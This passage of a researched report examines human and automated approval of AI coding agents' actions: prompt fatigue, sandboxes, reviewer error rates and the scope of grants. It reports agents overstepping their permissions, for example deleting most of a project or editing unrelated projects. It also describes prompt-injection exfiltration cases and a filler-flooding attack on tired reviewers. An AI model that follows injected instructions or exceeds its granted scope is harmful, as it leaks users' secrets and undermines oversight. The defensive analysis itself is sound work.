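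It isn't clear what those two percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares only of people with rules, about 24% of all users did. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

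These figures are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, because writing a rule takes deliberate effort. But a user may have good reasons to write one. Someone who runs the agent on a disposable machine with no secrets risks little by skipping prompts. Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic study of agent use, full auto-approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Between the same groups, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to 9%. Watching and interrupting can work well for edits, but an interruption may come too late to stop an outbound action.

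*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of such arrangements. It collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and most of the rest from social media, forums and blogs. The reports comprise 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. Among the cases of confirmed harm and the demonstrated attacks, 17% involved leaked secrets, which makes them relevant to outbound actions. Most of the others involved overwritten or deleted files.

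User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt had been uninformative, so six reports must belong to both groups. In most of the 80, the user had probably turned prompts off, so there was no prompt to approve carelessly. Zhong and colleagues argue that users do this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but public reports seldom establish a person's motive.

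The reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, either. People post when an agent wipes their drive but rarely when they refuse a bad command, so the collection leaves out nearly all the successes. Popular products also generate more reports. The count of 105 shows that this kind of failure recurs across products, but it does not imply a 36% risk.

An irritating restriction can lead to a larger loss if the user turns it off. In one of the reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar pattern with sandboxes. The sandbox blocks a legitimate command, the software offers to run it outside, and after enough of these offers the user disables the sandbox altogether.

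From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated reviewer. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a broad allow rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

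### Consent dialogs, browser warnings and security alarms

Older research suggests why testers might miss so much at the start of a session. *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a test of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, with variations in the wording and buttons. Polite requests and buttons that stressed a voluntary choice reduced the share who consented. People accepted more readily when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, and Böhme and Köpsell concluded that such agreements had probably trained them to accept blindly. If so, an approver could already be habituated before seeing the day's first prompt. But consenting to that dialog wasn't a mistake, so the experiment measured habitual acceptance without testing whether people failed to spot danger.

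People often heed browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data sent back by Firefox and Chrome to observe more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past about a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encryption certificate and 70.2% of Chrome's. The large gap between the two browsers suggests that the design of a warning matters. These warnings are only partly comparable to an agent's permission prompts, because a browser shows a malware warning when it has found something suspicious, while an agent's prompt may appear for a routine command.

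Alarms in a security operations centre, where analysts monitor a company's systems for attacks, are closer to the requests held by an egress policy. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners from such centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners reported very high rates of false alarms. Many alarms had what the researchers call a benign trigger, where the tool correctly detected an event that had a legitimate explanation. A request to an unfamiliar but harmless domain is much the same, because the policy correctly flags the domain as new but the operator still has to find out why the agent wants it. Analysts need to know the organisation well to dismiss such alarms, which is an argument for giving an operator more context. The study relied on practitioners' accounts of their work, so it doesn't measure how often tired analysts miss real attacks.

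### Does more context relieve fatigue or add to it?

Showing the agent's earlier tool calls could relieve fatigue by making prompts worth reading. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that asks the user to approve a dense line of shell code that only replaces one word in a file. A short command that runs a script can be just as opaque. Users learn very little from studying such prompts, so it is reasonable for them to stop. They would learn more from a statement that the attachment contains 1,840 raw invoice rows.

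But more context takes longer to read. At the median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues, fifty decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 32 minutes with the full log. If the reviewer is already short of time, the full log makes that worse. It could also speed up habituation, because consecutive requests in a long session share most of their history, so each log may look almost identical to the last.

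Their results give a rough idea of how much skipping would cancel the log's benefit. Volunteers refused 67.5% of unsafe requests with the log, 56.7% with the screen that showed the exact arguments, and 45.0% with the short description. If reviewers approve every prompt they skip, the log stops more unsafe requests than the short description only when they read it more than two-thirds as often. The log would lose its advantage over the exact arguments if it made reviewers skip about one in six of the prompts they would otherwise read.

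On this reasoning, whether an approver can take in the decisive part at a glance matters more than the amount of context. Even with the consent ledger, decisions took twice as long as with the short description, so a designer might show the history only where it is likely to matter and keep routine prompts short.

Extra material can also misdirect attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people supervising an agent tended to follow its path and lose sight of the rest of the web page. But in 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for a manipulative design when supervising. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, without having identified the manipulation. A reviewer who doesn't fully understand the history may still be able to refuse a request that looks out of place, as long as refusing is easy.

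In *Looks Fine to Me*, visible failures by the agent could prompt people to look more closely, but the effect didn't always last. The wording of prompts may be easier to control than reviewers' attention. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan drew on earlier research on consent fatigue and wrote prompts that described each action without recommending approval. This removes one thing that could encourage automation bias, though Yan did not compare neutral prompts with ones that made a recommendation.

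Nobody seems to have tested how showing a tool-call history affects reviewers over a long run of mostly harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues varied the display but stopped after 12 decisions, and Anthropic ran longer sessions but did not report varying what the prompt showed. In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to short prompts or prompts that include the history, and place a forbidden upload at a random point among dozens of ordinary requests. They would also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

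If reviewers with the short prompt caught 5% of the uploads late in a session, such a study would need about 430 people per group at that stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Hossain and colleagues needed far fewer because each volunteer judged six unsafe requests. Showing reviewers that many unsafe requests in a single session would reduce the number of people needed, but it would also lead them to expect more unsafe requests.

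## How can fewer requests reach a person without missing dangerous ones?

In April 2026, OpenAI published a snapshot of its coding agent Codex at work inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those and denied 7. A person would have needed 6.6 hours to make the 720 decisions at 33.2 seconds each, the median time with the consent ledger in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

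Volunteers with the ledger had the best catch rate in that study, but they also refused legitimate requests most often. If the 7 denied requests were the only bad ones, then at those volunteers' rates the person would stop about 5 of them and refuse about 101 legitimate requests. Roughly 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistakes.

This is only an illustration that combines two unrelated studies. Trębacz and colleagues, who published the snapshot, call it illustrative and note that the ratios depend on the use and the sandbox settings. Nobody has shown that the 7 denied requests were bad. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven out of 720, so false alarms alone could explain every denial. Still, a person who reviewed every request would spend most of a working day to stop a handful at best.

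### Fixed rules and sandboxes

The easiest way to spare a person a decision is to make it in advance with a fixed rule. In Claude Code's automatic mode, tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without review. A fixed rule takes almost no time to apply and gives the same result however many requests came before.

Rules can also work when an attacker has deceived the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Asking the employee to approve the upload might not have helped, because the employee thought the task was genuine. An automated reviewer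 that relies on the user's words would have found the instruction in the user's own prompt. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the upload, such as a rule that blocks it whatever its purpose.

A destination rule doesn't check what the agent sends or whose account receives it. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own servers, so its rules allowed them. In the reported attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved, and a person shown only the destination would probably have approved it too. Anthropic now treats allowing an address as allowing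 every function available there, and its proxy rejects requests to its servers that don't carry the session's own token.

Rules that users write tend to be too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex with its checks switched off. Claude Code's automatic mode sets aside the broad rules it recognises, though Anthropic says its list of them is incomplete. Software can also write the rules, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system whose generated rules covered only 71% of the constraints needed.

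A sandbox reduces prompts by limiting the damage an action can do, so that nobody has to approve it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how it counted them or how many concerned the network. The reduction is probably smaller for an egress policy, because a sandbox removes prompts about file edits and local commands, but a connection to an unfamiliar domain still triggers one.

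The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. Sandboxes also need maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also block a company's own security software. For example, Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which customers' security software couldn't monitor.

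### Session-wide grants and approved plans

A user can also approve one kind of action for a whole session. Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish a one-off approval from permission for a session or longer. The longer permission removes later prompts of the same kind, including any for dangerous actions. For example, if the user allows emails to the auditor after the agent sends totals.csv, the agent can then send report.csv without asking.

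Wang, Li and Tian observe that such grants only widen the agent's access, since no product they surveyed has a principled way to narrow it again. Users may not intend the wider access. In a survey before a user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Salerno and colleagues' advice not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence of what the user will want in future.

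*Options, Not Clicks* also tested standing prohibitions. Participants wrote a constraint in plain language, such as never sending a certain tax form to others, and a system called Conleash enforced it while an agent worked. Mistakes in a prohibition often do less harm than mistakes in a permission, because an overly broad prohibition blocks a legitimate email, while an overly broad permission can allow a leak.

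Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger decision before the agent starts. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of single prompts. Reviewing a plan is also a good time to catch a misunderstood goal, which is easier to correct before the agent has done any work.

But an agent may not follow the plan a person approved. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on everyday tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the step an agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions, an assumption that is wrong in such cases.

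Prompt injection makes this worse because it can happen after the approval. In the invoice case, a plan to reconcile the invoices, add up the totals and email a summary to the auditor would deserve approval, but the agent reads the vendor's note only later. Plan approval can therefore replace individual prompts only if software enforces the plan. Software could check the attachment more easily against a plan that names totals.csv than against the user's phrase "summary totals only".

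### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can take over most decisions that rules and sandboxes leave open. OpenAI reports that Codex sessions using its reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The two figures measure different things, and both come from the vendors.

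The table gives the error rates the companies have published. A dash means the test set contained only the other kind of action.

| Reviewer and date | Test set | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 tool calls by employees' agents | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
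| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | – |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% (12% before changes) | Not reported |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Requests that internal users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | MonitoringBench, hard cases | 3.9% | – |

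The test sets differ too much to rank the two companies. Anthropic's 17% is the only miss rate in the table that comes from an agent's real mistakes, but it is based on about 9 misses, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% is the miss rate for injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses not very serious. On MonitoringBench, OpenAI counts a success if the reviewer would reject any action in a run, which is easier than catching the harmful one.

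The 5.7% and 0.7% figures are the most relevant to outbound actions because they come from tests that involved data leaving the environment. Those tests were synthetic, though, and an overeager agent that uploads a report to the wrong site may be harder to catch than one that posts a password to a stranger's server.

A fairer comparison would give several reviewers the same commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this for most of the systems it tests, but it runs Claude Code's reviewer on another vendor's model, gpt-5.6-luna. That reviewer's scores therefore don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

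In Trajectory Labs' injection test for Anthropic, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with its automated reviewer on, down from 19.03% without checks. No attack succeeded against Claude Code with its reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models and not all of a product's possible safeguards, because the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results came out.

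### Why Anthropic's reviewer looks twice

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. When it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

The first stage alone would refuse 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second reduces that to 40, but raises the share of synthetic leaks that get through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

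A company could instead send the 850 flagged actions to a person, who would need 7.8 hours to review them at 33.2 seconds each. If that person matched the volunteers' best catch rate, the filter and the person together would stop about 74% of the synthetic leaks, compared with 94% for the two automated stages. Adding a person after a sensitive filter therefore isn't necessarily safer than adding a second check by the model. This comparison again combines unrelated studies, and a security specialist might do much better than a volunteer.

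False alarms do less harm when the agent can recover from them. In OpenAI's snapshot, Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so only 3 of the original 10,000 actions reached a person.

### What the makers still want people to check

Both companies warn against relying on their reviewers alone. Anthropic wrote in March that its reviewer was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended manual review of changes to such infrastructure. OpenAI says its reviewer does not guarantee security or protect against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

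Wang, Li and Tian object more generally that if injected text can manipulate the agent's model, it might also manipulate the model that checks it. They also argue that people remain essential because only the user knows what the user wants. As evidence, they report that none of the 21 products they surveyed in April 2026 automatically checks actions against the user's intent. That count was already debatable, since in March Anthropic had described a reviewer that does this. Their argument about what only the user knows is stronger, because no reviewer can infer, for example, that the user privately distrusts a particular supplier.

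Some Anthropic customers who rely on the automated reviewer for most of their work still check messages to other people before the agent sends them. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who set the reviewer not to approve emails or chat messages, and an engineer at Nuro who checks each code review before the agent sends it. An engineer at Gusto verifies every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. These examples come from customers Anthropic chose to feature.

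### A gate that asks only when evidence is missing

Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an execution gate, which decides without asking anyone. They used two small open models as agents, with 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs per model in each setting. In one setting, software approved every request. In the other, the gate blocked whatever the monitor judged to be a violation or could not judge.

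| Agent | Unsafe effects without gate | Unsafe effects with gate | Harmless tasks completed without gate | Harmless tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented nearly nine-tenths of the unsafe effects, but each agent lost four harmless tasks. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds. The gate was compared only with no review, so the results don't show that it works better than a person. The gate also relies on a complete record and a precise policy, which real deployments often lack.

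Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gate send the "unknown" cases to a person instead, and the workload would probably be small. In their separate test, the monitor returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 legitimate requests. At those rates, a stream of 1,000 requests with 10 violations would produce about 17 unknown cases, nearly all legitimate. A person could review them in about nine minutes, compared with more than nine hours for the whole stream.

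If the person did as well as the volunteers, this would let through about 14 more legitimate requests per 1,000 and one extra violation in roughly every 8,000. The gate would still block about 41 legitimate requests per 1,000 that it had misclassified as violations.

The estimate is probably too favourable, because the volunteers had complete evidence and the unknown cases are those with missing evidence. An attacker might also move the decision from the gate to a person by creating gaps in the evidence, for example by passing a file through a remote tool server. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

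The invoice case brings out the differences between the remedies. The answers below are reasoning from how each one works, not test results.

| Remedy | Would it stop report.csv from going to the auditor? |
|---|---|
| Rule on destinations | No, because the auditor is an approved recipient |
| Sandbox | No, if the agent may send email from it |
| Session-wide grant | No, once the user has allowed emails to the auditor |
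| Approved plan | Only if software compares the attachment with the plan |
| Automated reviewer | Probably, if the tool calls show that the agent selected raw rows |
| Gate based on lineage | Yes, if the record includes event 4 and the monitor applies "totals only" correctly |

### When asking is better than allowing or blocking

A filter has to select the requests that are worth a person's time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three approaches on the same 18 actions: asking about every action, letting the assistant ask when it is unsure, and following standing rules that the user wrote. Salerno and colleagues report that people approved most of the overreach themselves, so whether to ask depends on how risky the request is and how likely the person is to catch a bad one.

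Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $L$ the loss if a harmful request goes through, and $B$ the value of a legitimate one. Asking costs $c$ in time and interruption. The reviewer catches a share $d$ of harmful requests and wrongly refuses a share $r$ of legitimate ones. If a blocked request is worth nothing, the expected values are:

$$\text{allow} = (1-p)B - pL$$

$$\text{ask} = (1-p)(1-r)B - p(1-d)L - c$$

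$$\text{block} = 0$$

Asking beats allowing when the second value exceeds the first, which simplifies to

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot r \cdot B$$

The left side is the loss the reviewer can be expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of asking plus the value of the legitimate actions the reviewer wrongly refuses. Asking beats blocking when

$$(1-p)(1-r)B > c + p(1-d)L$$

Here the value of the legitimate actions that get through has to exceed the cost of asking plus the losses the reviewer misses.

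Suppose a review costs $c$ = \$1, which is about 33 seconds of someone's time at \$108 an hour, and a dangerous request that gets through costs $L$ = \$1,000. If the reviewer never refuses a legitimate request, asking them is better than allowing the request automatically once the probability $p$ that it is dangerous exceeds $c/(dL)$, where $d$ is the share of dangerous requests the reviewer catches. Anthropic's paid testers caught 17% early in a session, which gives a threshold of 0.59%, and 5% late in a session, which gives a threshold of 2%.

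If the 7 denials among the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot were correct, $p$ would be 0.97%, between the two thresholds. Asking about all 720 would cost \$720. A fresh reviewer who caught 17% of the dangerous requests would prevent an expected \$1,190 of losses, more than the cost of asking, but a tired one who caught 5% would prevent only \$350.

Blocking sets an upper limit on the range in which asking makes sense. The limits below assume $B$ is \$20, and the last row uses the volunteers' rates with the consent ledger.

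| Catch rate $d$ | Wrongful refusals $r$ | Asking beats allowing above | Asking beats blocking below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 2.00% | 1.96% |
| 17% | 0% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.50% | 6.2% |

Asking the tired reviewer is not the best choice at any risk level. Allowing the request is better below a risk of about 2%, and blocking it is better above that. The volunteers caught more than four times as many bad requests as the fresh testers, but the risk above which asking is better than allowing is hardly any lower for them, because the harm from their wrongful refusals offsets most of the benefit. Without those refusals, that threshold would be 0.13%.

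Allowing and blocking are equally good when $(1-p)B = pL$, and asking has its greatest advantage at that point. Putting this into either condition gives a general test of whether a reviewer is worth asking at any level of risk:

$$d - r > c\left(\frac{1}{B} + \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

In the example, the reviewer's catch rate must exceed the wrongful refusal rate by at least 5.1 percentage points. If Anthropic's testers refused 8.3% of harmless commands, as the volunteers did with the short description, the fresh testers would meet this threshold but the tired ones would not.

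When $L$ is very large, $1/L$ is close to zero, and the test depends on how the burden of asking compares with the value of the action. Higher stakes make blocking better than allowing at lower levels of risk, but they don't make it sensible to ask a weak reviewer. Anthropic's design for Cowork follows similar reasoning. Cowork users often can't read shell commands, so Anthropic recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary instead of asking users to judge exceptions.

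The formulas depend on an accurate estimate of $p$, and an attacker will try to make a harmful request look like one with a low $p$. $B$ also overstates the loss from a wrongful refusal if the agent can try again. But the formulas still show how a good filter helps the reviewer. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts without removing any harmful ones. The share of harmful requests among the remaining prompts rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, just enough to make asking the fresh reviewer worthwhile. Fewer prompts may also keep the reviewer fresh for longer.

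### Treating attention as limited

So far, each decision to ask has been treated as separate, but every prompt may make the reviewer worse at the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity $C$ and then deteriorates. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$q(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

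Each review beyond $C$ lowers the chance by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A guard (an automated filter) gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. Dangerous actions get through if the guard sends too few for review, or if it sends so many that the tired reviewer approves them.

| Capacity $C$ | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
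|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to a person is worse at all three capacities, but Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The shares of 64% to 72% aren't targets for a company either, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, while in OpenAI's snapshot the reviewer denied 1% of the requests it saw.

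Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100% accuracy, so fatigue causes all its mistakes. But Anthropic's testers missed most commands even when fresh, so cutting the number of prompts would help people like them much less than the simulation suggests.

Some evidence from outside the simulation supports targeting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which sending selected cases for human review raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The benefit depends on the filter ranking requests well, since leaving out requests at random would also leave out dangerous ones.

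Ranking is difficult partly because people disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. It labeled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. The reviewers were simulated, but real colleagues could easily differ as much over whether an agent may install an unfamiliar package.

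An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless filler. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 filler actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 filler actions, after which its chance of success also rises. An injected web page could try this against an egress policy by making the agent contact dozens of harmless new domains before the malicious upload. An operator with a key that approves all pending requests, as in NemoClaw, might be especially vulnerable.

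### Choosing the moment to ask

Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. Their model estimates the total time a task will take if the user checks the agent's work at certain steps. Each check takes time. If the work is wrong, the user also has to search the steps since the last check for the first error, and the agent has to redo everything from there. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

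In a five-step example, the agent's chances of success at each step are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. After the user verifies the first step, the model schedules the next checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so checks are more frequent where the agent is less reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and simulated agents. Compared with a single check at the end, it cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Most of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer because of the extra checks. Each check was 38% shorter because people had to consider only the most recent steps. Approval prompts might likewise be quicker to review if they showed what the agent had done since the user's last check.

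The schedule itself doesn't carry over to outbound actions. In the model, a check always reveals an error, which amounts to setting $d$ at 100%. The model also counts only time, so the worst result of a mistake is having to redo the work, but redoing the work can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

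### Keeping the reviewer attentive

Some proposals aim to improve the reviewer's performance rather than reduce the number of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company slows its agents down, pauses less important ones or adds reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents gives up speed, which is often the reason for using them. The paper also proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are irreversible, external or unfamiliar. Every outbound action is external, so this division alone would do little to shorten a queue of outbound actions.

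*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. The paper suggests rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside later defects. However, a fresh reviewer may know less about the task and need the agent's history even more.

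A company would learn little about its reviewers by auditing long runs of approved outbound requests, because when harmful requests are rare, the audit would flag a perfect reviewer almost as often as one who approves everything without looking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes adding deliberate friction at important moments and training people to recognise their own fatigue. Friction may make a reviewer stop and think, but it also makes each request take more time and effort, so it makes sense only for a small number of requests.

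Planted tests measure attention more directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes putting wrong but harmless proposals among the real ones to see whether the reviewer notices, and blocking the planted ones before they take effect. The share the reviewer catches estimates $d$, which can't be estimated from the approval log.

It takes many tests to estimate a reviewer's catch rate reliably. If one request in 100 were a test, someone who reviewed 720 requests would see about 7 tests, and a reviewer with a 17% catch rate would probably catch one or two. Measuring a rate of 17% to within 10 percentage points takes about 50 tests, so a company would have to combine results from several reviewers or wait for weeks. The tests might also make reviewers more alert by making bad requests less rare, in which case the measured rate would hold only while the company kept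 planting tests.

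## What exactly does an approval or a refusal authorise?

An approval can authorise anything from one email to every future connection to a server, and the button doesn't always show which. In NemoClaw, approving one blocked request adds its endpoint to the running policy. Suppose an operator approves a connection to the company's email provider so that the agent can send totals.csv to the auditor. Unless the policy restricts the traffic in some other way, the agent can then send any file to anyone through that provider without another prompt.

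NVIDIA has given different accounts of how long such an approval lasts. In its early documentation, it wrote that approved endpoints stay in the policy "until the sandbox stops". In June 2026, it wrote that approvals survive a restart and disappear only when someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. Its instructions as of December 2026 fit the June account, because they tie the approval to the life of the sandbox instance, but they also use the phrase "for the current session", which an operator could easily misread. Restarting a sandbox to clear old approvals would probably leave them all in place.

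Codex offers more choices. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a user can accept a command once, accept it for the session, or accept it and change the standing rules for commands. A single network approval can cover several requests, because Codex groups simultaneous requests to the same host, protocol and port under one prompt. A February 2026 change note in *exec-server*, part of Codex's open code, says that "allow once" covers only the requests already waiting, while "allow for session" also covers later ones to the same destination. A third choice allows a host in future, and a later change, *fix: persist future network host approvals across sessions*, makes that choice carry over into new sessions.

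Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes similar choices for the data company's own agent, but there a lasting approval covers a tool rather than a destination.

| Choice | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex: allow a network request once | Waiting requests to the same host, protocol and port | Those requests only |
| Codex: allow network access for the session | All requests to that host, protocol and port | The session |
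| Codex: allow a host in future | Requests to that host | Later sessions too |
| NemoClaw: approve | Requests that match the approved endpoint | Until someone destroys the sandbox |
| Snowflake: allow once | One tool call | That call |
| Snowflake: allow for session | All calls to that tool | The chat |
| Snowflake: always allow | All calls to that tool | Indefinitely, on that machine |

Snowflake's longer grants can be the broadest of these, since one of the tools is a shell, which can run almost any command.

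Lasting grants are useful for routine work, but they need limits. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends tying each one to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments, and making it revocable. High-risk operations should either not qualify or need regular reconfirmation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide for the software around a model, adds that the software should show what a grant covers before saving it, and should save it where the model can't write, so that an agent can't extend its own permissions. In the same guide, permission to run a command outside the sandbox covers only the identical command, so even an extra space triggers a new prompt. This is safe but could produce many prompts.

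### What practitioners think they are granting

Salerno and colleagues interviewed software practitioners between June and August for their October 2026 study, then based a survey on the recurring themes. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Most respondents were more willing to grant access if it was read-only (98.1%) or had clear bounds (81.3%), and less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task (67.3%). More than half (58.9%) said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which would rule out the invoice task.

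Two interviewees described agents that did more with a permission than they had expected. One gave the agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects as well. The other found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README. Neither agent broke a technical rule. The users had a task in mind when they gave permission, but the software recorded only where the agent could act.

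The survey is better evidence of what people want than of what they do. Although 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Salerno and colleagues relied on these self-reports and didn't observe any decisions. They also recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

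### From a stated wish to an enforced rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let users set their own rules for an agent. It divides the process into three steps: the user specifies a policy, software derives an internal rule from it, and a mechanism enforces that rule while the agent works.

In the invoice case, the user specifies "summary totals only". A language model might derive the rule that files for the auditor may contain sums but no individual invoices. Program code, another model or the user could then enforce it. If the model instead derived a rule against large attachments, a short list of individual invoices would still get through, even if the rule were enforced perfectly.

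A click on an approval button goes through the same steps. When the user clicks "allow for session", Codex turns the click into a rule about a host, protocol and port. The user may have meant to approve the auditor, this particular file or the email provider, but the click doesn't distinguish between them. The approval therefore often becomes broader at the derivation step, where the user can't see the change.

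Of the 21 systems, 12 reduced the user's effort in setting rules, 11 gave the rules a formal basis, and 12 enforced them predictably. None did all three, and none had a proof that its enforcement worked correctly.

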